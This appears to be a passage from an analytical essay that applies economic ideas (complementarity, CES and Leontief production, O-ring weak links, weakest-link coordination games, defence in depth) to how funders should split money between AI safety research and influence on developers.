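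Constant returns also simplify the budget-line test. The expression f₁₁ − 2f₁₂ + f₂₂ becomes −f₁₂(x + y)²/(xy), so a payoff with constant returns passes the test wherever its cross-partial is positive. The earlier example, x² + y² + kxy, quadruples when both inputs double, but its square root has constant returns. Taking the square root changes the cross-partial but not which division is best, since a larger payoff has a larger square root. The square root's cross-partial is positive exactly when k is above 2, which is also when spreading the budget becomes better than concentrating it. The original payoff's supermodularity was misleading because some of it came from increasing returns to scale.

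With diminishing returns to scale, the error goes the other way. If the payoff is the square root of a CES function, doubling both inputs multiplies it by only 1.41, and the cross-partial is positive only if σ is below 2. At σ = 5, research and influence are substitutes in both senses, yet the best split is still 88% to 12%. So it can be best to spread a budget over two inputs even when they are not complements.

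The term "complements" becomes more ambiguous with three or more inputs. When there are only two, each can always replace the other to some extent if the curves of equal payoff have the usual smooth, convex shape. With more inputs, a pair can have a negative elasticity of substitution, so that a rise in the price of one reduces demand for the other. Rutherford notes that, among three inputs, this can be true of only one pair. HET Website describes several rival measures, two of which can classify the same pair differently. A claim that two safety investments are "complements" should therefore come with a definition and preferably the payoff function the speaker has in mind.

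### Whether diminishing returns are enough

Much of the case for dividing a large gift rests on diminishing returns, and a sceptic might say that nothing else is needed.

One example supports the sceptic. If x and y are the amounts spent on research and influence, the payoffs xy and log x + log y are both highest when the budget is split equally. Under xy, the interaction between x and y is the only reason to split the money, while under log x + log y, which has no interaction, the only reason is diminishing returns. Because log x + log y is the logarithm of xy, the two payoffs rank every pair of plans in the same order. If another donor has already paid for some research, the funder should therefore shift the same amount towards influence under either payoff. Nobody could tell from the best division of a fixed budget which payoff is the true one.

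The sceptic is right that diminishing returns can be enough to justify spreading the budget, but they aren't necessary. In the portfolio with means of 10 and 8, each further dollar of research is worth the same as the last if influence is held fixed, and the funder still diversifies once k is above 2. Diminishing returns and complementarity both count in the budget-line test, and one can substitute for the other, because the test requires only that the gain from moving money from one input to the other diminishes.

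The two payoffs imply different spending decisions once the funder can choose the total. If the funder divides a budget B evenly, xy gives B²/4, so the next dollar is worth B/2, which rises with the budget. Under log x + log y, the next dollar is worth 2/B, which falls. A funder with another good use for the money should therefore spend on safety only up to some point if the payoff is the sum of logarithms, but should spend either nothing or a large amount if it is the product. The choice of payoff also matters for a foundation that can fund only research because its rules forbid political work. Its research is worth nothing under the product unless someone else supplies the influence, whereas under the sum of logarithms the value of its research does not depend on whether others do so.

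### Spreading within a package and across packages

So far we have treated research and influence as two lump sums. In practice, influence often promotes a particular piece of research. One grant might develop a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models while another persuades developers to run that test. We'll call such a matched pair a package and assume that the funder could support two of them. Each package is worth xy, where x and y are the research and influence in that package, and the total payoff is the sum of the two packages' payoffs.

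With four units to spend, the funder can put two units of research and two of influence into one package, for a payoff of 2 × 2 = 4. Putting one unit of each input into each of two packages yields 1 + 1 = 2. The funder should split the money evenly between research and influence, which are complements, but put all of it into one package.

If each package is instead worth (xy)^(1/4), concentrating the money gives 4^(1/4), or about 1.41, and dividing it still gives 2. Dividing is now better, although the best split inside a package is the same as before. If each package were worth (xy)^(1/2), both plans would give 2.

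How to divide money within a package depends on how well its inputs replace each other, while how many packages to fund depends on returns to scale, meaning how a package's payoff changes when both inputs double. The general form of the CES function in Bergstrom has a parameter for each property, with ρ for substitution and another, which I'll write as h, for returns to scale. Doubling both inputs multiplies the payoff by 2^h.

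The funder should concentrate its budget on one package when h is above 1 and spread it over several when h is below 1. Bergstrom's condition for the function to be concave in every direction is that neither ρ nor h exceeds 1.

Real packages may have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. A small team can't finish a test that anybody would adopt, and a very large one soon runs out of useful improvements. Suppose that a package with b units of well-divided money is worth b²/(1 + b²). A budget of four units gives 0.94 if spent on one package, 1.6 if split equally between two, 2 if split among four, and 1.6 if split among eight. The best size is the one with the highest payoff per dollar, which here is one unit. The funder should bring each package up to that size before starting another.

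Spending totals by category can hide a serious mistake. A funder who spends two units on research in the first package and two on influence in the second has split the budget evenly between research and influence. But if each package is worth xy, where x is its research spending and y its influence spending, the total payoff is zero, because neither package has both research and someone to promote it.

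This danger is smaller when influence is general. Good relations with a developer's safety team might help with any technique, so the same two units of influence would count toward both packages. One unit of research in each package then gives 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, the same as concentrating the research in one package. If each technique also has diminishing returns, spreading the research is better than concentrating it.

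### What a larger budget should buy

If the funder's budget grows from $100 million to $120 million, Topkis's theorem can't establish that research and influence should each get at least as much money as before, because the join may again be unaffordable. Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, found conditions under which this conclusion still holds.

The idea is to compare four plans the funder can afford. Suppose the best plan for $100 million is $60 million for research and $40 million for influence, and someone proposes splitting $120 million into $50 million for research and $70 million for influence. The funder could also split the $100 million into $50 million for each, and the $120 million into $60 million for each.

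| | More research | Less research |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $100 million | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| Budget of $120 million | 60 and 60 | 50 and 70 |

In both rows, going from right to left moves $10 million from influence to research. The move was worth making in the first row, since 60 and 40 was the best plan. The second row has $20 million more for influence on each side. If the inputs are complements, the extra research is worth at least as much as before. If influence has diminishing returns, cutting it from 70 to 60 hurts no more than cutting it from 50 to 40. So the move is worth making in the second row too, and the proposal to cut research can't beat 60 and 60.

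The argument needs both conditions, and Quah extends it to any number of inputs. A larger budget does not reduce the best amount of an input if the payoff is supermodular and is concave when the other inputs increase together and that one stays fixed. If these conditions hold for every input, a larger budget lowers none of them. The payoff need not be concave overall. R × I qualifies even though doubling both inputs quadruples it. The result also holds if each input gets more expensive as the funder buys more of it, as might happen when a funder competes for a limited number of researchers.

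For two inputs, the conditions are easy to check. According to Quah's (2007) *Supplement to “The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems”*, a larger budget does not reduce research if more research always helps, more influence never hurts, influence does not have increasing returns, and the cross-partial is never negative. The portfolio with means of 10 and 8 meets these conditions. As its budget rises from $50 million to $200 million, research rises from $50 million to $125 million and influence from nothing to $75 million. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Dziewulski and Quah later characterised the whole class of payoff functions for which a larger budget raises every input, in *Comparative Statics With Linear Objectives*.

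Complementarity alone does not put a payoff in that class. Take 3R + I² + RI/2, where research (R) and influence (I) are complements but influence has increasing returns, as a political campaign might if it achieves little until it is large. The budget-line test gives 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, which is positive, so the best plan always spends the whole budget on one input. With a budget of 2, research alone gives 6 and influence alone gives 4, so all the money should go to research. With a budget of 4, research alone gives 12 and influence alone gives 16, so all of it should go to influence.

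## Fixed proportions and funding the scarcest input

A funder usually adds to stocks of research and influence that others have already built. When those stocks are far out of balance, the best way to spend new money can differ greatly from the best overall mix. The difference is greatest when neither input can replace the other at all, which is the limit that the CES family approaches as ρ falls.

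### The Leontief function

A car needs four tyres and one steering wheel. A workshop with 40 tyres and 7 steering wheels can build 7 cars, and a forty-first tyre will not help it build an eighth. Economists describe production of this kind with a Leontief function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. For research R and influence I, it is

f = min(R/a, I/b),

where a and b are the amounts of research and influence that one unit of payoff requires. The scarcest input is the one with the smaller ratio, and it alone determines the payoff.

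The scarcest input is the one whose stock supports the least payoff, which may not be the one with the smaller stock. With 60 units of research and 20 of influence, if a unit of payoff takes one unit of each, influence is scarcest and the payoff is 20. If a unit of payoff takes four units of research and one of influence, there is enough research for a payoff of 15 and enough influence for 20, so research is scarcest although there is three times as much of it.

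From here on, each unit of payoff requires one unit of each input. With 60 units of research and 20 of influence, another unit of influence adds 1 to the payoff and another unit of research adds nothing. Under diminishing returns, which are less extreme, that unit of research would still add something. With research fixed at 60, the payoff rises in a straight line as influence grows from 0 to 60, then stays flat. Economists call the point where the line flattens a kink. At the kink, gaining a unit of influence adds nothing but losing one lowers the payoff by 1, so the marginal value depends on the direction of the change.

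The inputs interact only at the kink. Elsewhere the cross-partial is zero, because a small change in the abundant input leaves the marginal value of the scarce one at 1. An analyst who tried small changes around 60 units of one input and 20 of the other would not detect the interaction. The function is still supermodular under the definition that compares whole plans. Starting from 20 units of each, one more unit of research or of influence alone adds nothing, but one more of both adds 1. A funder who judges grants one at a time would stop there, even with money left.

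### Kremer's O-ring function

Few real inputs are needed in proportions as fixed as those of tyres and steering wheels. Even a weak effort to persuade developers may get something adopted, and better research then makes what they adopt more useful. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a less rigid function that suits such cases. The title refers to the O-rings whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts.

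Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks. The quality of the worker on a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5%. Mistakes are independent, so, leaving out capital, expected output is

nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly. Ten tasks done at 0.95 leave only 60% of the value, so a long chain can be much weaker than its weakest link.

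Suppose research has a quality of 0.9 and influence a quality of 0.3, and the payoff is their product, 0.27. Raising research by 0.1 increases the payoff to 0.30, while raising influence by 0.1 increases it to 0.36. The gain from research is a third as large, but under the Leontief function it would be zero. Raising either quality by 10% raises the payoff by 10%, so influence is the better purchase only if a 10% increase in it costs less than a 10% increase in research.

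A bottleneck also reduces the value of work elsewhere. If quality halves in two of the tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from better work on every other task. Kremer points out that people in those other tasks then have less reason to acquire skill, which lowers output further. Researchers might likewise put less effort into a field whose results nobody applies.

Quantity can't make up for quality in this function. A restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, and a funder who needs a negotiator developers trust gains little by hiring two they don't trust.

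Kremer argues that the function fits facts such as the enormous income gaps between rich and poor countries, but allows that each of these facts may have other causes. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines complementary inputs with links between industries in a model that can easily generate 50-fold differences in income. Both models show how much damage weak links could do, but neither proves that weak links cause the gaps.

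### Balancing stocks with unbalanced spending

The stocks are again 60 research and 20 influence. The funder has 30 units of money, and each unit of either input costs 1. The table compares three ways to spend the money under three payoff functions. The square root of the product ranks plans exactly as a two-task O-ring function does, and the plain average treats the inputs as perfect substitutes.

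| How the funder spends 30 | Research and influence afterwards | Leontief | Square root of the product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on influence | 60 and 50 | 50 | 54.8 | 55 |
| Half on each | 75 and 35 | 35 | 51.2 | 55 |
| All on research | 90 and 20 | 20 | 42.4 | 55 |

Under the Leontief function, all the money should go to influence. This leaves the two stocks nearly equal, whereas an even split of the money leaves more than twice as much research as influence. The same plan is best under the square root of the product, where a unit of influence is initially worth three times as much as a unit of research and is still worth slightly more after the funder has bought 30 units of influence. Under the plain average, how the money is split makes no difference.

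An even split is a fairly safe choice for a funder who starts with nothing and doesn't know ρ. When there are existing stocks, the same reasoning favors even totals after spending, so splitting the new money evenly out of caution may be a large mistake.

The loss from a poor allocation depends on how strong the complementarity is. Compared with the best plan, an even split loses 30% of the payoff under the Leontief function, 6% under the square root of the product and nothing under the average. Putting everything into research loses 60%, 23% and nothing, respectively. These percentages make the bad plans look better than they are, because part of the payoff comes from existing stocks. With no new money, the payoff would be 20 under the Leontief function and 34.6 under the square root. A funder who buys only research therefore achieves none of the possible gain under the Leontief function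 and 39% of it under the square root.

### When the scarcer input costs more

Now suppose a unit of influence costs 3 and a unit of research still costs 1. The same 30 units of money can buy 10 units of influence, 30 of research, or 5 of influence and 15 of research.

| How the funder spends 30 | Research and influence afterwards | Leontief | Square root of the product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
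| All on influence | 60 and 30 | 30 | 42.4 | 45 |
| Half on each | 75 and 25 | 25 | 43.3 | 50 |
| All on research | 90 and 20 | 20 | 42.4 | 55 |

Each payoff function now has a different best plan. Under the Leontief function, the funder should still buy only influence, because more research adds nothing, whatever its price. Under the plain average, a unit of either input adds the same amount, so the funder should buy the cheaper one.

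The square root of the product gives the even split a slight advantage. Under this function, the next dollar does the most good when spent on the input whose existing stock would cost less to buy at current prices. Sixty units of research at 1 each would cost 60, and so would 20 units of influence at 3 each, so neither input is scarcer by this measure. Spending half the money on each raises both figures to 75. When influence cost 1 per unit, the figures were 60 and 20, so influence was clearly scarcer.

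A funder should therefore judge scarcity per dollar, unless the proportions are truly fixed. The highest price worth paying for influence depends on ρ. In a CES function with equal weights, a unit of influence at these stocks is worth 3^(1 − ρ) units of research, which is 1.7 units at ρ = 0.5, 3 near ρ = 0 and 9 at ρ = −1. A funder who believes that ρ is −1 should start with influence if it costs less than 9 times as much as research. The price is irrelevant to the choice between the two inputs only in the Leontief limit, and even there it affects whether safety is the best use of the money. If influence costs 3 per unit and research costs 1, each unit of payoff costs 3 while research is plentiful and 4 once both stocks have to grow.

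### When the scarcest input is the wrong thing to fund

Sometimes money can buy only a limited amount of the scarce input. Influence may depend on a handful of people whom developers already trust, and higher salaries will not quickly produce more of them. Suppose influence costs 1 per unit but only 10 more units are available. A funder with 30 units of money can buy all 10, which brings the stocks to 60 of research and 30 of influence and leaves 20 units of money. Under the Leontief function, spending the remaining money on research would not raise the payoff, so the funder should keep it or spend it on another cause. Under the square root of the product, spending it on research would raise the payoff from 42.4 to 49.0, so the funder should buy more research.

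Kremer describes a similar limit in developing countries. Bottlenecks create high returns to the missing skills, but markets may not remove a bottleneck in a public good such as police protection or electricity. An input can have a high marginal value even when no one is able to supply more of it.

The scarcest input can also change as the funder spends. With 60 units of money and both prices at 1, research becomes the constraint once 40 units have gone to influence. Spending all 60 on influence leaves research at 60 and influence at 80, for a payoff of 60, whereas spending 50 on influence and 10 on research gives a payoff of 70.

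A third input can make this change happen sooner. Suppose the work also needs engineers to build the research into developers' systems, and the stock of engineers is 30. The first 10 units of money spent on influence raise the payoff from 20 to 30. Every input then has a marginal value of zero, so the funder has to plan the rest of the spending together. A funder with 30 units who ranks the inputs once and buys only the scarcest ends with a payoff of 30. Dividing the last 20 units equally between influence and engineers would raise the payoff to 40.

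It may also be possible to avoid the scarce input altogether. In Kremer's example, McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. Firms that do this depend less on unreliable suppliers, but they have more steps of their own that can fail.

In the running example, researchers might be able to make a technique so cheap and convenient that developers adopt it without persuasion. Suppose this plan takes two units of research per unit of payoff, and the field can follow only one of the two plans. The payoff is then the larger of min(R, I) and R/2. With 60 units of research and 20 of influence, the new plan gives 30 and the old one gives 20. If influence costs 1 per unit, a funder with 30 units of money should buy influence, which gives 50, compared with 45 for research. If influence costs 3 per unit, buying it gives 30 and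 buying research gives 45, so the funder should buy research even though it was already the more abundant input.

Having a second plan can turn complements into substitutes. Raising influence from 20 to 40 adds 20 to the payoff when there are 40 units of research, but adds nothing when there are 90, because the plan that needs no influence already gives 45.

In Kremer's model, firms also choose how many tasks their product takes. A farmer can scatter seeds and wait, or can build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and grow seedlings in a nursery. The elaborate method yields more if every task goes right, but it has more tasks that can fail, so it suits people who do each one well. For instance, compare a four-step plan worth 100 if every step succeeds with a two-step plan worth 60. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the four-step plan is worth 66 on average and the two-step plan 49. At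 70%, the four-step plan is worth 24 and the two-step plan 29. When several inputs are weak, a funder may do better to support a plan that needs fewer inputs than to strengthen the weakest one.

### When several funders follow the same rule

A rule that is right for one funder can fail when several apply it at once. Suppose three funders each have 30 units of money, both inputs have a price of 1, and the stocks are 60 of the first input and 20 of influence. If each funder ignores the others and buys influence, the stocks end at 60 and 110, and the Leontief payoff is 60. They could have used the same money to bring both stocks to 85, for a payoff of 85.

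*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for donors with Leontief preferences, who want to raise the smallest amount that any charity they support receives. In one example, a donor with $900 supports charities A, B and C, and a donor with $100 supports C and D. If each donor divides the money evenly, C gets $350 and D gets $50. But C gets $300 from the first donor alone, so the second would do better to give all $100 to D. A, B and C then receive $300 each and D receives $100, and neither donor can improve on this by changing only their own gifts.

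Brandt and colleagues prove that donors of this kind always have exactly one such equilibrium and that it is efficient, meaning that no other division would help one donor without hurting another. Donors can reach it without a central organiser, as long as the charities disclose what they receive. If each donor repeatedly spends a fixed budget in the way it likes best, given what the others have just done, the overall division approaches the equilibrium.

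This result is encouraging for funders willing to pay for either input, but it assumes that the donors have already set their money aside for charity, so none can respond to the others by giving less.

### Weakest-link goods

Coordination is harder when each funder can supply only one input and can also keep its money. One might be a foundation whose rules forbid political work, and the other a donor with good political connections but no way to judge research. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called such a shared good a weakest-link good, because everyone gets the level that the smallest contribution allows. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) graphs the choices of two contributors, each of whom does best to match the other's contribution, up to the most he would ever be willing to give.

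Suppose two funders each value a unit of payoff at 1.5 and pay 1 for each unit of their own input, and there are no existing stocks. If one gives 10, the other can match it for a net gain of 15 − 10 = 5. Giving 11 would cost 1 more and add nothing, reducing the net gain to 4. Giving 9 would save 1 but lose 1.5, reducing it to 4.5. The best reply to 10 is therefore 10. The same reasoning applies to any other amount that both can afford, so every matched level is an equilibrium, including zero.

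As in the earlier game between two donors, both funders gain most at the highest matched level. Hirshleifer expects them to reach the highest one that both are willing to pay for, and they would choose it if they could make a binding agreement. But a funder who starts giving while the other waits loses 1 on every unit.

Existing stocks can remove the problem for a while. With 60 units of research and 20 of influence already in place, the influence funder gains 0.5 on each of the next 40 units it adds, and needs the research funder only once the stocks are equal.

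This differs from ordinary free-riding. If the payoff were the average of the two inputs, a unit from either funder would raise it by 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to the giver and 1.5 to the two together. Each funder would prefer to keep its money whatever the other did, so neither would give in the only equilibrium. With a weakest-link good, a funder who is confident that the other will give has no reason to withhold its own money.

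A funder considering giving 30 would gain 15 if the other funder matched it and lose 30 if the other gave nothing, so giving is worth the risk only if the chance of a match is above two-thirds. With three funders supplying three inputs and deciding independently, each of the other two would have to be about 82% likely to give.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested how costs affect such choices. Students in random pairs each chose an effort between 110 and 170 and received the lower of the two efforts in pennies, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. The cost per unit was a quarter of a penny in some sessions and three-quarters in others. At either cost, any effort level that both students choose is an equilibrium. Efforts began near the middle of the range in all sessions, but in the last three of ten rounds they averaged 159 at the low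 cost and 126 at the high cost.

The two funders pay 1 for a unit worth 1.5, so their cost is two-thirds of its value, closer to the high cost than the low one. For two players, the theoretical dividing line is one half, because above it a player loses more by giving too much than by giving too little. Coordination is harder with more players. Goeree and Holt describe an earlier experiment with groups of 14 to 16. When the cost was one half, over three-quarters of players chose the lowest possible effort by the last round. When effort was free, 96% chose the highest.

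Foundations are in a better position than these students, who sat in separate booths and met a random partner in each round. Kremer doubts that we should worry much about an economy lacking two complementary goods when each is missing only because the other is. He considers such equilibria fragile because a few people could agree to leave them, and it would then be in their interest to keep the agreement. Two large funders are well placed to make such an agreement, provided they know about each other.

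### Pledges that depend on the other funder

LessWrong's *Commitment Mechanisms* defines an assurance contract as a commitment that several people make on condition that the others make it too. Under such a contract, the two funders could each name a maximum and both pay the smaller of the two amounts. A funder who names 30 pays 30 if the other also names 30, 10 if the other names 10, and nothing if the other names nothing.

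Each unit the funder pays now comes with a matching unit, so it gains 0.5 on every one and cannot end up giving alone. Offering its whole budget is at least as good as offering any smaller sum, whatever the other funder does. Both could still offer zero, and neither could then change the result alone. But a funder no longer needs a two-thirds chance that the other will give for an offer to be worthwhile.

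A one-sided offer can also work. If the research funder commits to matching each unit of influence up to 30, the influence funder gains by giving 30. Brandt and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with a more general scheme, in which donors make offers that depend on how much others give and to which charities. With many donors and conditions, working out who should pay what becomes a computational problem.

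Giving first, openly and irrevocably, can serve the same purpose, because the other funder's best reply is to match the gift. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the theory when subjects chose in sequence, but found only partial progress towards the ideal when they chose simultaneously. Unlike a conditional pledge, giving first carries the risk that the gift will go unmatched, since the other funder may value the payoff at less than the cost of matching. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when contributors know only their own costs, a weakest-link good has several equilibria and even the best is inefficient.

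A promise is less useful when nobody can enforce it. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players in a minimum-effort game discuss their plans while committing to them step by step. Payoffs rose significantly, and the players coordinated more efficiently than those who had several forms of nonbinding communication. Funders could similarly release money in stages, paying each installment after the other side has paid its share of the previous one.

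In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) combined a laboratory experiment with game theory and found that the success of negotiations also depends strongly on the kind of commitment the parties negotiate. They suggest that separate national commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, tend to achieve little, and that a single rule for everyone, such as a minimum carbon price, might do better. The finding may not fully apply to weakest-link goods, because climate negotiators mainly have to overcome free-riding, but a simple common rule is also easier for two funders to check.

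The rule should match units of the inputs rather than dollars, because input prices can differ. If the inputs are needed one for one and a unit of influence costs twice as much as a unit of research, matching dollar for dollar buys two units of research for every unit of influence, and one of those two is wasted. The research funder should instead offer one dollar for every two that the other funder spends on influence.

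## Whether layered defences are complements or substitutes

Engineers rarely rely on one safeguard to prevent a disaster. A nuclear power station must run reliably, but it also needs monitoring and emergency plans in case something fails. Engineers call this defence in depth, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to it, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*.

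People who recommend defence in depth often call the safeguards complementary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for AI systems that act on their own, describes these protections as "complementary layers in a defense-in-depth strategy, not as substitutes". In everyday English, this means that a designer should use several. But in the economic sense, two safeguards against the same danger are usually substitutes, because each reduces the risk that the other can remove.

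### Layers and routes

A route is one way to catastrophe, and a layer is one safeguard on a route. Suppose a route has two layers, either of which is enough to stop the catastrophe. If the layers fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, safety is 1 − q₁q₂. With no layers, catastrophe is certain. One layer that fails half the time raises safety to 50%, and a second one like it raises safety to 75%. The second layer adds less than the first, so the layers are substitutes.

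Now suppose there are two routes and catastrophe follows if either stays open. If s₁ and s₂ are the chances of blocking each route, safety is s₁s₂. When both are 50%, safety is 25%, and blocking the first route for certain adds 25 percentage points. If the second route is already certain to be blocked, blocking the first for certain adds 50 points, so the two blocks are complements.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* mostly argues that different defences block different routes to failure. For example, limits on a system's actions can't fully make up for corrupted data it took in earlier, and a system with sound data still needs those limits. These defences are therefore complements. But the survey adds that each layer also covers some of the gaps in the others, and to that extent they are substitutes.

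With two layers on each of two routes, safety is

(1 − q₁q₂)(1 − q₃q₄).

If all four layers fail half the time, safety is 56.3%. Suppose a grant can cut one layer's failure rate from 50% to 25%. A grant to layer 1 raises safety by 9.4 percentage points. The table compares what a second grant would then add with what it would have added at the start.

| Layer that gets the grant | Gain at the start | Gain after a grant to layer 1 |
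|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, on the same route | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Layer 3, on the other route | 9.4 | 10.9 |

This payoff is neither supermodular nor submodular, so Topkis's theorem and the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee don't apply to it. A funder who can make two grants should make one on each route.

The complementarity between routes matters most when the risks are large. If each of two routes carries a 5% risk, closing one cuts the total risk by 4.75 percentage points on its own and by 5 once the other is closed, so an evaluator who adds up the separate gains will be nearly right. If each route carries a 60% risk, closing one cuts the total risk by 24 points on its own and by 60 once the other is closed.

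As with Kremer's O-ring function, an improvement of a given size is worth more when made to the weaker factor, which here is the more dangerous route. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* derives the best division of money for problems of this kind and compares it with the choices of 2,072 participants. They responded appropriately to how effectively money could reduce each risk, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

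Multiplying the chances assumes that any one catastrophe is final. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that society survives with lower consumption, where averting one makes averting another less valuable. In one example, each of two coming disasters will halve consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert one if it were the only one coming, but 40% if the other were coming too, because people who expect to be poorer value each remaining unit of consumption more. If averting each costs 35% of consumption, either project is worthwhile while the other disaster is still coming, but society does best to avert only one. For a funder worried about extinction, multiplying the chances is the better model because extinction is final.

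### Research and influence inside a layer

Research and influence are not two layers. A technique protects people only if it works and developers apply it, so both are parts of the same layer. If r is the chance that the technique works and i the chance that developers apply it, the layer holds with probability r × i. With two such layers, safety is

1 − (1 − r₁i₁)(1 − r₂i₂).

Research and influence are complements within each layer, while the layers are substitutes for each other. For example, a technique might have an 80% chance of working and a 50% chance of being adopted. Raising the chance of adoption to 75% adds 20 percentage points to the probability of safety if this is the only layer, but 10 points if another layer already works half the time.

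Influence may instead be general, so that developers apply either every available technique or none. Safety is then i × (1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)). With two techniques that each have an 80% chance of working and a 50% chance that developers apply them, safety is 48%. A third technique of the same quality would add less than 2 percentage points, whereas raising the chance of adoption to 60% would add 9.6. Adding techniques can therefore improve safety very little if developers remain reluctant to apply them, even if every technique is good and they all fail independently.

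### Percentage points and halvings

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% and each of two layers would halve it. Either layer alone cuts the risk to 20%, a gain of 20 points. Both together cut it to 10%, a gain of 30 points, which is less than the sum of their separate gains, so the layers are substitutes. On a logarithmic scale they don't interact, because each layer contributes one halving and both together contribute two. The product q₁q₂, like R × I earlier, has no interaction term on that scale.

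Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether two causes of a disease interact. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, and 4.50% for those with both. Together, the two exposures added 4.39 percentage points to the risk, more than the 1.40 expected from summing their separate effects. They also multiplied the risk by 41, less than the 53 expected from multiplying their separate effects. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative one. If both causes affect the disease at all, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so reporting that they "interact" is not very informative without naming the scale.

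To choose between the scales, VanderWeele and Knol consider what a limited supply of treatment would achieve. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second, so a doctor with only 100 doses should give them to the second group. For the same reason, a funder should measure changes in risk in percentage points.

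Measuring risk reduction in halvings is still convenient for dividing a fixed sum among layers on one route, because the plan with the lowest log risk also has the lowest risk. But it can mislead a funder who is deciding how much to spend in total. Starting from a 40% risk, successive halvings reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5, and at some stage the money would do more good elsewhere. It can also mislead a funder who is comparing routes, since halving a 40% risk removes 20 points while halving a 2% risk removes 1.

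### Three layers against extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use halvings to divide money among three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild if it does. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

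where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the formula holds even when the layers tend to fail together.

Cutting c by 10 percentage points lowers p by 0.1 × g × e. The same improvement in prevention is therefore worth more when response and resilience are weak, which makes the layers substitutes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to compare relative changes and ask which of the three probabilities they can halve most often, since halving any of them halves p. If c is 20% and e is 10%, cutting c to 10% lowers p as much as cutting e to 5%.

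The weakest layer therefore doesn't get priority for funding, whereas the scarcest input does under fixed proportions. It may even be the worst layer to fund. Halving a failure rate of 100% means stopping half of all cases, while halving a rate of 2% means stopping only one more case in a hundred. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a large asteroid strike that caused a catastrophe would almost certainly cause a global one, and it is unclear that anyone could do much about that. They would spend nothing on response and put the money into detecting and deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply.

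"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" recommends funding prevention, response and resilience when each layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk. The argument rests on diminishing returns, which can justify spreading money even over substitutes. A small budget may run out before a second layer becomes equally good value, so the paper describes defence in depth as optimal "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". The analysis leaves out any effect that work on one layer has on another, such as traffic restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research into a treatment.

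The advice to spread money across layers depends on how quickly money reduces each layer's probability of failure, which they don't specify. Suppose that a layer given x units of money fails with probability exp(−ax), where a measures how effective the money is. Each halving of that probability then costs the same amount. For two layers, the risk is exp(−a₁x₁ − a₂x₂), and the best plan puts everything into the layer with the higher a, however large the budget. If a is 2 for the first layer and 1 for the second, and the budget is 4, putting everything into the first layer leaves a risk of 0.03%, compared with 0.25% for an even split.

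Returns diminish in this example, since each unit of money removes fewer percentage points of risk than the one before. But money spent on the first layer lowers the value of the next unit in both layers by the same proportion, so the next unit still removes twice as much risk in the first layer as in the second.

Spreading the budget makes sense only if each successive halving of a layer's failure rate costs more than the last. Suppose that the failure rate is (1 + x)^(−a) instead. With a = 1, the first halving costs 1 unit, the second costs 2 and the third costs 4. If a is again 2 for the first layer and 1 for the second, spending reduces the log of the risk at a rate of 2/(1 + x₁) in the first layer and 1/(1 + x₂) in the second. The funder should fund only the first layer until these rates are equal, at x₁ = 1, and then keep 1 + x₁ at twice 1 + x₂. A budget of 4 therefore splits into 3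 and 1. This leaves a risk of 3.1%, compared with 3.7% for an even split and 4% for funding the first layer alone.

In this example, any budget above 1 unit is "relatively large". If each successive halving of a layer's failure rate costs the same, no budget counts as relatively large. A funder who wants to follow the advice of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore needs to know whether the second halving would cost much more than the first.

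### Alignment techniques that may fail together

Multiplying failure rates can make a set of mediocre safeguards look extremely safe. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is 10%, the same as using just one of them and ten times the rate of the single good technique.

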